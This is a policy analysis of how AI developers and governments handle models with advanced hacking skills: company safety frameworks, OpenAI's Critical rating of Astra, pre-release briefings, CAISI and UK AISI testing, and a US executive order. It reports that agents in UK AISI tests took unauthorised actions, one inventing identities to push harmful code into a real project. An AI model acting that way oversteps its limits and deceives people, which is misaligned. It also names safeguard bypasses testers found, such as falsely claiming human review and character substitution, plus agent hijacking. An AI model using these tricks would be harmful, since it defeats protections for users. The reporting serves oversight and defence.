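Of the three main company policies, only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both describes in detail the cybersecurity capabilities that trigger extra duties and ties a halt in development to one capability level. Its second version, from April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI designed them to prevent "severe harm", by which it means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

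OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI must then secure the model against theft and have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it. Large-scale use inside the company also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. In February 2026, OpenAI first released a model that it treated as High.

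A model can reach Critical in either of two ways:

- It can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end when someone gives it only a general goal.

At this level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It can then resume development, and it can release the model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Restricting access can help OpenAI meet the condition for release, because the framework accepts users' trustworthiness as one possible argument that a release is safe.

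Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets a "critical capability level" for cyber attacks, the point at which a model without protective measures may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Once a model reaches that level, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model and what similar public models can already do. For misuse, this test applies only to external release, so the company may keep developing the model and using it internally without passing. The company must also protect the model's files adequately. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

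Anthropic's policy did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview. The decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", according to a footnote in the Anthropic system card. The current version of that policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Its capability thresholds cover known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research, but not hacking.

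The omission is awkward for a policy on catastrophic risk, since hacking was the main reason for Anthropic's most important release decision of the year. In the company's defence, the policy is meant to cover only the most extreme harms. But no rule required the decision, so Anthropic can reverse it without breaking one.

All three companies also leave room to respond to competitors. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

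Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Earlier versions of its policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. It now argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The invented example raises the same problem with the rival that appears after 60 days. A company that expects a rival to overtake it has less reason to wait, and its rivals can reason the same way about it.

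### How OpenAI applied its rule to Astra

Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training and testing.

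Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown, also in response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covered. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

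The company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. It relied partly on Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench and partly on expert-led tests. In one test, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a single file. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In another, Astra combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

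These results are serious and go beyond what Irregular saw in its own tests of Astra. Still, one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI also summarised the threshold as exploits developed "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than the framework's "without human intervention". The framework lets the company judge the evidence as a whole, and OpenAI chose the more cautious rating.

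OpenAI released Astra to the public despite the rating. Two days before the release, Fried reported that OpenAI planned to make the model broadly available but limit its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Under the framework, OpenAI can release a Critical model once it judges the model's safeguards sufficient. The release may still have surprised readers of Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), which had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release.

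Whether OpenAI followed the rule on development is less clear. The company slowed development a great deal but continued smaller-scale training and any work that met the new security requirements. That fits the framework if those requirements amounted to the "Critical standard" that OpenAI had to specify first. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Neither the announcement of the rating nor the launch announcement cites a new version. OpenAI therefore wrote the detailed requirements for a Critical model when it already had one, then judged for itself whether it had met them.

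### Marketing, or a shortage of computing power?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors how good the model is. Anthropic's announcement was open to the suspicion that it was a bid for publicity, because outsiders could check so little of it in April. After the release of GPT-5.5, withholding Mythos Preview looked even more like a way to get attention for an ordinary step forward.

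The best reply is that independent tests confirmed a jump in the model's ability to write exploits. The evidence on finding flaws was more mixed, so some of the publicity was probably exaggerated. Willison, who was not one of Anthropic's partners and so had no access to the model, found the security risks credible and thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

Caution also cost the companies money. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public and paid for much of its partners' usage. OpenAI delayed training and accepted that its safeguards would annoy paying customers. These costs don't rule out a publicity motive, because good publicity can be valuable. But a company can benefit from publicity and still be right about the danger, so suspicion about its motives doesn't settle whether withholding the model was justified.

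Other sceptics suspect that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer Mythos Preview to everyone. Large models are expensive to run, and citing safety makes a company look better than admitting to a shortage of chips. A developer short of computing power would usually charge high prices, limit usage or start a waiting list. Anthropic instead chose partners that maintain important software and restricted them to security work. But those restrictions would also have saved computing power, so they don't rule out a shortage.

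The later releases are better evidence of whether a shortage of chips explains why developers hold models back. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so they should need about the same computing power for the same work, yet Anthropic restricted only Mythos 5. OpenAI likewise released Astra broadly and restricted only its most advanced cyber capabilities. A shortage can't explain either decision. It could still have made it easier for Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April, when the company had only one version of that model and no public release to compare it with.

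## What do developers tell governments before release, and through which channels?

Officials need information about a model to judge a decision to withhold or release it. Much of this comes from the developer, through private meetings, test results or access to the model, so what officials can do next depends on what the developer gives them.

### What a developer can pass on

The simplest thing a developer can give a government is a description of what the model can do, for example that it finds zero-days and writes exploits without human help. Officials can use the description to warn other agencies, ask for money and staff, or urge power companies and hospitals to install patches faster. But they can't check it, and a short description can mislead even when it is true. For example, saying in April that Mythos Preview could take over a company network would have been true, but it would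 have left out that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in UK AISI's test, on a simulated network that nobody was defending.

Officials can compare test results like these with those for older models. They can also ask how much computing power each attempt used, whether the safeguards were on and which version of the model the company tested. But the company chose the tests, and if it never tried the model on the software that runs a water plant, a water regulator learns little from the results.

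A list of unpatched vulnerabilities is more useful in the short term, and more dangerous. Suppose a model finds the flaw in the hospital X-ray program from the earlier example, and the developer tells CISA before a patch exists. CISA could advise hospitals to accept images only from senders they know. But if the details leaked, an attacker could build an exploit without access to the model, and an intelligence agency could use the flaw for its own break-ins. The software's maintainer is usually the better person to tell. In April, Anthropic publicised flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux that it had already reported to their maintainers, and patches for all of them were out by then.

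A release plan sets out the launch date, the first customers and the safeguards. With three weeks' notice, CISA could put extra staff on call and tell operators which patches to install first. Officials can also object while the company can still change the plan, as they did when OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 in June.

Officials who have access to the model do not have to rely on the company's account of it. They can choose their own tests, including tests based on secrets they would never show the company. If the terms allow it, they can also use the model to search their own software for flaws.

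With ordinary access, however, the safeguards hide part of what the model can do. For example, a tester might give a model 100 attack tasks and find that it completes 3. The tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the safeguards blocked it. If a version without safeguards, which Anthropic calls "helpful only", completes 60 of the same tasks, the model has the skill. The tester can then try to trick the protected version. If it now completes 40 tasks, the safeguards stop careless users but few determined ones. A government that never sees a version without safeguards may underestimate the damage if attackers steal the model or get around its filters.

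### What Anthropic told officials about Mythos Preview

Anthropic has publicly described its early contacts with the US government only in outline. It mentioned "ongoing discussions" in its announcement of Project Glasswing, and it wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview that it had given the model to outside groups for testing, including unnamed "government organizations". The tests covered hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic used the results in its overall assessment of the model's risks.

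Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed the company's talks with the government at a public event in Washington in April. "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff," he said. He added that Anthropic would also talk to officials about its next models. Business Reporter said it was unclear which agencies were involved.

Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) gives a fuller account from an unnamed Anthropic official. The official said that Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government before any external release, and that its discussions included CISA and CAISI. Anthropic described the model's full capabilities for attack and defence, the risks, and how it was managing them. By this account, the briefings covered at least part of a release plan. The official did not mention a list of unpatched flaws.

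Anthropic also told Platformer that the briefings came before the launch of Project Glasswing. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) is a shorter version of the Nextgov/FCW article and leaves out the timing. All of these reports rest on what Anthropic told journalists, so they count as a single source. The company had a reason to look cooperative during its dispute with the Pentagon. But it named two agencies that could have contradicted it, so the basic claim is probably true.

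It is unclear exactly when officials were briefed. Anthropic wrote on 7 April that many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If "external release" means the first partner's access, officials probably heard about the model by March. If it means the public announcement, some private companies may have had the model before senior officials knew what it could do.

A briefing also did not always lead to access. Two sources told Axios on 21 April that CISA did not have Mythos Preview. CAISI was reportedly testing the model and the NSA was using it. Anyone at CISA who had attended the briefing would have known that the model could find flaws in every major operating system, but could not have run it on CISA's own software. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials negotiating wider access for civilian agencies.

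By then, those negotiations involved Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The White House and Anthropic both confirmed that he met administration officials on 17 April, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration wanted more agencies to have the model. CISA apparently got it later. In July, The Next Web (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the agency was using Mythos to audit government code and had already found many vulnerabilities. Reuters could not establish how much code the agency had checked or how serious the flaws were, and everything known about the audit comes from anonymous sources.

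### Briefings for Congress and for agency technology chiefs

In April, Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to a committee aide. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that the briefings covered the new models and their implications for critical infrastructure security. They also touched on a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an "industrial scale".

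The briefings of committee staff are better documented than the briefings before release, because both companies commented on them. Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff on what its models can do. OpenAI said it had held several briefings for House and Senate committees that week, and one for the White House. But only the aide has given details of what the companies told the committee staff.

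Congressional staff can draft laws, question agencies and advise on budgets, but they can't test a model or patch a network. They therefore mainly need to know how fast models are getting better at hacking and which public services are least prepared.

Anthropic held briefings on 7 and 8 May for agency chief information officers, who run the government's computer systems, according to several unnamed sources in Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*. The sessions focused on defending agencies against attacks that use models such as Mythos Preview. In mid-May, Anthropic executives also briefed members of the House committee.

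Project Glasswing was already a month old when the technology chiefs were briefed in May, so they heard well after Anthropic's private partners. The public did not get a model of this class until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, which gave the agencies about a month to prepare for general release. Nothing in the accounts suggests that Anthropic told them the date.

### OpenAI's briefings on GPT-5.4-Cyber

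In April, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, to users it had vetted. The following week it demonstrated the model in Washington to about 50 people who work on cyber defence across the federal government. Most of them oversaw day-to-day security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*.

Attendees could judge whether the model would help them and could apply to use it. They could hardly influence the decision to release it, because the limited release had already begun. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. The event was therefore partly a product demonstration, though a useful one for agencies whose old systems are hard to patch.

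At the event, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that offering models with different levels of restriction would let more organisations, such as local water utilities, use advanced tools. Sasha Baker, who leads the company's national security policy, hoped to work with departments on their most important uses and to set up ways to share information about threats.

OpenAI also approached state governments and the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Axios reported that the company was starting briefings that week to get the allied governments vetted and signed up. If so, the allies heard directly from the company rather than through the US government. Axios didn't name the agencies involved or its sources for the Five Eyes briefings.

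OpenAI may have told the US government about GPT-5.4-Cyber before the limited release. It already had an agreement with CAISI that covered major models before their public release, and the Axios report covers only the days after GPT-5.4-Cyber became available. But the reported meetings were about getting a tool to defenders, whereas Anthropic says it warned officials about Mythos Preview before outsiders had it.

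### CAISI's testing agreements

Meetings like these depend on what a company chooses to say, whereas CAISI's agreements are meant to give the government its own evidence. The centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements in August 2024, as memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute said it would also suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding.

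The two institutes soon tested OpenAI's o1 together, before OpenAI released it in December 2024 (NIST, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). They published an overview of their findings and a technical report, so outsiders could see what the government had examined.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, does not list the changed terms, but the stated purpose had clearly shifted from mostly safety in 2024 to an emphasis on national security in 2026. CAISI also wanted the government to understand "the state of international AI competition".

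The 2026 announcement has more detail about how the tests work. The models that developers give CAISI often have reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other parts of the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. A nuclear weapons specialist, for example, could check a model's answers without revealing to the company which details were correct. Because outside experts can take part, developers can't assume that only CAISI's staff will work with their models.

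By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on leading models that were still unreleased. The agreements cover testing both before and after release, and CAISI did not say how many of the evaluations took place early enough for a company to change its plans. Readers also can't tell from the total how long each evaluation lasted.

CAISI has little power if a company refuses to take part. Participation is voluntary, and the centre has no permanent basis in law, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The article adds that companies gain from taking part, because they help define what counts as a safe model and may increase demand for AI security products. It proposes judging CAISI by whether its assessments change what companies release and how, which is a better measure than the number of evaluations.

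### Weaknesses that government testers found

The clearest case of government tests leading to a repair before release concerns Anthropic's safeguards. Government researchers received early versions of them, along with data from the classifiers, and looked for ways around them. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic then changed the safeguards.

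SecureWorld describes two of the weaknesses found through CAISI's work with Anthropic. A user could get past the safeguards by claiming that a person had already reviewed the request, or by replacing some characters in the text. Anthropic patched both, which suggests that early testing led to changes, but SecureWorld does not say whether the patches came before or after a launch.

CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and carry out tasks for a user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could control the agent's session remotely and impersonate the user. CAISI's attack, which worked about half the time, combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to follow instructions that its user never gave. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

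UK AISI repeatedly attacked the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it versions without safeguards and let it read the misuse monitor's written reasoning. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed its products, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its classifiers. Some of these weaknesses might have gone unnoticed without that access, since ordinary users can't see a monitor's reasoning and would have had to guess why one attempt failed and another worked.

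All of these repairs were to safeguards or the software around a model. A developer can add a better filter in days, but it can't remove a model's skill at hacking as easily. If testers find the skill itself too dangerous, CAISI's agreements leave the developer to decide whether to restrict the release.

### British access, and its limits

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) works directly with American developers. It says it does so to help governments understand the risks and to help companies make their systems more secure. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described the company's work with UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, as voluntary. Anthropic said both institutes had access at various stages of a model's development and received internal security information and versions of its systems that it never offered to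 the public.

A voluntary arrangement can change from one model to the next. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong reports that the decision caused concern in the British government. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies, including Anthropic.

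A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported that AI agents took unauthorised actions in tests where it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. The agents took 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. Ticong reports that in one run, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a real open-source project and made up identities to win over a maintainer. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

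The episode shows why governments want models with fewer safeguards and why developers may hesitate to hand them over. UK AISI found a tendency that a test with normal safeguards might have missed, but its test also reached people who had not agreed to take part. Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations. The pause may explain why UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. Another possible reason is that the model was restricted to selected US organisations, although UK AISI could test Mythos 5 under a similar restriction.

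British officials had no access to Mythos 5.1 before launch, so they had to rely on Anthropic's own results. In the company's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world. UK AISI could not repeat its earlier test on the new model before release to see whether the problem had become rarer in that test too.

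### Telling the government about a discovery

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data secret and to prove who sent it. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

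A company can tell officials that a model has a dangerous skill without teaching them that skill. An official who hears that Mythos Preview writes exploits doesn't learn how to write one. A full explanation of a mathematical weakness, however, contains the method of attack, and a reader with enough expertise and computing power may be able to use it without any AI model. Once a company has shared the method, it can't withdraw it the way it can close a user's account.

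A discovery is easier to check than a developer's claims about a model. Specialists can examine a mathematical argument directly, while officials need access to the model, and often weeks of testing, to confirm such claims. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid.

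Withholding the models would not remove the weaknesses either. They have always been in the mathematics, and the companies pointed out that laboratories outside America are also doing research. The makers of the hospital program could issue a patch, but no single maintainer can do that here. Everyone who uses the affected methods has to switch to the post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and do not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030.

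A warning that names an algorithm can help an attacker by showing other researchers where to look, but a vague warning can cause confusion. On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography. Two days later, the NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies and called for faster upgrades, while US agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. The companies and the administration coordinated their statements on 5 December to avoid a repeat.

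Anthropic publishes some of its cryptographic findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that Anthropic researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other worked only on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, so publication helped other researchers without putting anyone's data at immediate risk.

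Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the December findings from its US partner through classified channels, a different route from OpenAI's April briefings. When journalists asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said those questions were "for NSA". An ally in this position depends on Washington as well as the developer for what it learns and when.

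## How does the US framework for early government access work?

Before June 2026, American developers largely decided which officials to brief and when. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, offers them a common procedure. A developer can ask whether its unreleased model is good enough at hacking to need special handling, give officials access for up to 30 days, and then work with them to choose which outside organisations get the model next. Every step is voluntary. The order gave officials 60 days to write a framework setting out the details, but the White House then declined to publish the framework.

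The signed order was narrower than planned. Trump had cancelled the release of another version more than a week before the signing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft called for 90 days of access.

### What Section 3 sets up

Section 3 of the order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge. They must consult several White House offices and the Commerce Department, but the order does not mention CAISI, the department's testing centre.

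The agencies must first build a classified benchmark to test how well AI models can hack. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting CISA and the White House. The more natural reading is that the director both decides where the threshold lies and rules on individual models, since the order names nobody else to rule on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it this way, and the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the NSA a gatekeeper. Read literally, though, the phrase could mean only that the director decides where the threshold lies.

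The agencies also have to design the voluntary framework with developers. It should let a developer find out whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose the "trusted partners", the organisations that get the model early to protect critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for who can be a trusted partner.

In the order, the 30-day period comes before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which may be months before the public gets it. Officials would therefore see a model before the first private users do, which may not have happened with Mythos Preview. Many reports, such as Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

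The order does not limit the time between release to partners and general release. It also has no separate rule for a developer that wants to skip the partners and sell to everyone at once.

Section 3 ends by ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that Trump could lawfully have created such a requirement only by relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by getting a new one from Congress. The clause limits only Section 3, so it did not stop the government from using a different power to put export controls on Fable 5 ten days later.

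### One model from first contact to general release

In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes a model called Osprey in January 2027 and finds that it writes working exploits.

On 4 January, the developer asks the government whether Osprey is a covered frontier model. Asking is voluntary, but the developer can't work out the answer alone because the threshold is classified. Officials will need either the developer's test results or access to Osprey. The order doesn't specify which, or whether this stage counts toward the 30 days.

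On 25 January, the NSA director designates Osprey as covered. The designation alone does not oblige the developer to do anything. Officials share their assessments "as appropriate", so the developer may learn only that Osprey passed the threshold, not by how much.

Officials can get access at most 30 days before trusted partners do. The developer wants partners to have Osprey on 3 March, so officials could get it as early as 1 February. The developer may also offer them only ten days, or refuse. If it agrees to give access, it first has to settle how officials will protect the model from leaks, theft and dishonest insiders. Ropes & Gray advises developers to study these terms before they opt in, because the order mentions the protections without giving details.

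Officials then examine Osprey. The order sets no pass mark and lists no possible outcomes. If officials find on 28 February that Osprey can break into equipment used by power companies, they can ask the developer to delay the release, but Section 3 gives them no power to require a delay.

The developer and officials choose the partners together. The developer might propose 40 software makers, and officials might want to add 20 water utilities and remove a foreign bank. The order has no rule for settling a disagreement. Since joint selection is also voluntary, the developer could withdraw and use its own list.

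The partners get Osprey on 3 March, and the public gets it on 1 June, 120 days after officials did. Someone who had read that the government gets models 30 days before public release would have expected that release in early March.

A developer that refuses to take part faces no penalty under the order. But Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes tend to become the expected standard, especially once competitors have joined. A company that stays out may then face informal pressure or damage to its reputation.

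### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Other parts of the order apply whether or not a developer shares its models. Under Section 4, the attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Ropes & Gray therefore suggests that companies check whether their own agents could exceed their authorized access.

Section 2(d) deals with the flaws that AI models find. It gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The White House launched the clearinghouse in mid-July, about two weeks after the deadline.

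The clearinghouse is meant to stop defenders from duplicating each other's work. If five organisations ran the same AI model on the hospital X-ray program from the earlier example, all five might report the missing length check, and two might also report flaws that don't exist. The small company that maintains the program would then have seven reports to read, while nobody had checked the program that hospitals use for blood tests. A clearinghouse could divide up the scanning, confirm which reported flaws are real, and tell the maintainer which to fix first. It would also help get the patch to hospitals.

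The clearinghouse could save maintainers a lot of time by checking reports, since most of Mythos Preview's reports on curl were false alarms. But someone still has to write a patch for each confirmed flaw, and this part of the order offers maintainers no money for that work. It also sets no target for how many flaws the clearinghouse should help to fix or how quickly.

Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate. Ropes & Gray points out that someone suing a company might later subpoena the flaw data. A 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats may protect participants from some lawsuits and antitrust claims, but only if the law covers what they share.

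### What is known about the unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft were at the meeting, according to two Fortune reports that differ on who else came. Forlini's sources mentioned a variety of smaller companies, while a source in Nolan's (2026) *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* said only a handful of companies were in the room for the discussion of the framework. Nolan reported that those present agreed to the arrangement. Forlini called the document a "current draft" and said it was unclear whether it was final.

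Everything public about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about such meetings. They told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Closed-source means the developer keeps the weights to itself. The framework reportedly does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

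If the reports are right, this definition does not match the order. The order's threshold depends only on hacking ability, while "national security risks" could include biological weapons. "State-of-the-art" also normally means as good as the best models available, which keep improving. A model as dangerous as Mythos Preview might have counted as state-of-the-art in April 2026 but not a year later, even if the power stations it could attack were no safer.

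The exclusion of open models is harder to defend. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once it is published, so a review before release would be especially useful. Nolan notes that the exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But a voluntary American scheme could hardly have made Chinese companies submit their models to the NSA. Including open models would mainly have affected American developers, who could have used the review to find dangerous skills before publishing the weights.

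The people who spoke to Axios also said that officials from several offices would carry out the review and that the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. They said "employees" would have limited access during the 30 days. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict the internal use of unreleased models, which many earlier proposals did not address. But the order calls for protection against insider risks when the government has access, so the limit may apply to government employees instead.

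Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testers would then examine something close to the finished product, whereas UK AISI's first published results on Mythos Preview came from an early version. But a developer with a launch date and waiting customers has less time and less reason to change the model if testers find a serious problem.

It remains unclear who can become a trusted partner and whether foreign governments qualify. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments, which would matter greatly to UK AISI. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and Conner's article shows that it was still secret in mid-October.

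### How much of it needs to be secret?

The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. A test might involve a router flaw that only the NSA knows about, and publishing the test would reveal the flaw. Developers could also train their models on published tests, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores a poorer guide to real skill, as Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench probably was.

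The case for keeping the threshold secret is weaker. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but points out that American export controls have long used public thresholds. A company could look up the permitted length of an encryption key and know whether the rules applied to its product, while the government kept its own assessment methods secret. De Mooy proposes a similar approach for AI, such as a public list of hacking skills that would lead to a review.

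The amount of computing used in training is another possible public threshold. An earlier US rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A developer can calculate this figure before training begins. But it is a poor measure of danger, because better methods produce the same skill with less computing, and extra training that takes little computing can add new skills later. De Mooy would therefore use this figure only to decide which models need a closer look.

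Neither argument for secrecy explains why the public can't see the rest of the framework, such as the rules on who may use a submitted model or how officials choose trusted partners. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The White House official told Axios that officials wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" an unclassified document "to everyone". That is true, but it isn't a reason to withhold the framework.

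On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) had support from both the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Center for American Progress. The signatories accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They added that Congress needs to see it while writing its own rules for frontier models. A redacted version would meet most of these demands without revealing the tests.

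De Mooy suggests publishing yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, which would be useful to the public even if the tests stayed secret. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained that outsiders can't judge whether the benchmarks are any good when both the framework and the evaluations are secret.

### Who gains from the secrecy?

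Smaller developers complain that they can't see rules their largest competitors have already read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A company that attended the August meeting can plan its next launch around the review, while a start-up can't tell whether it would need to set aside a month or what secure storage would cost.

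The disadvantage may be smaller than it sounds, because the framework reportedly leaves out open models and probably many less advanced ones. Developers of those models can release them without any review, which may help them catch up. Nolan reports that some of them worry instead that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A bank, for example, might well pick a model that had been through a government review over one that hadn't, even if the review had no pass mark.

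The choice of trusted partners could have larger effects, because a software company that gets a model 90 days before its rivals can fix its products first and may find other commercial uses for the model if the terms allow them. In early August, De Mooy put the number of organisations with approved access at roughly 100 and noted that nobody had published the selection criteria. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving early access to only one party's national committee before an election. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it without public criteria.

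The Federation of American Scientists objects mainly to the NSA's role. It argues that if one agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The order reduces this problem a little, because the Treasury and CISA share the job of building the benchmark and the NSA director has to consult other officials. But they are all part of the government, and the director can overrule them all.

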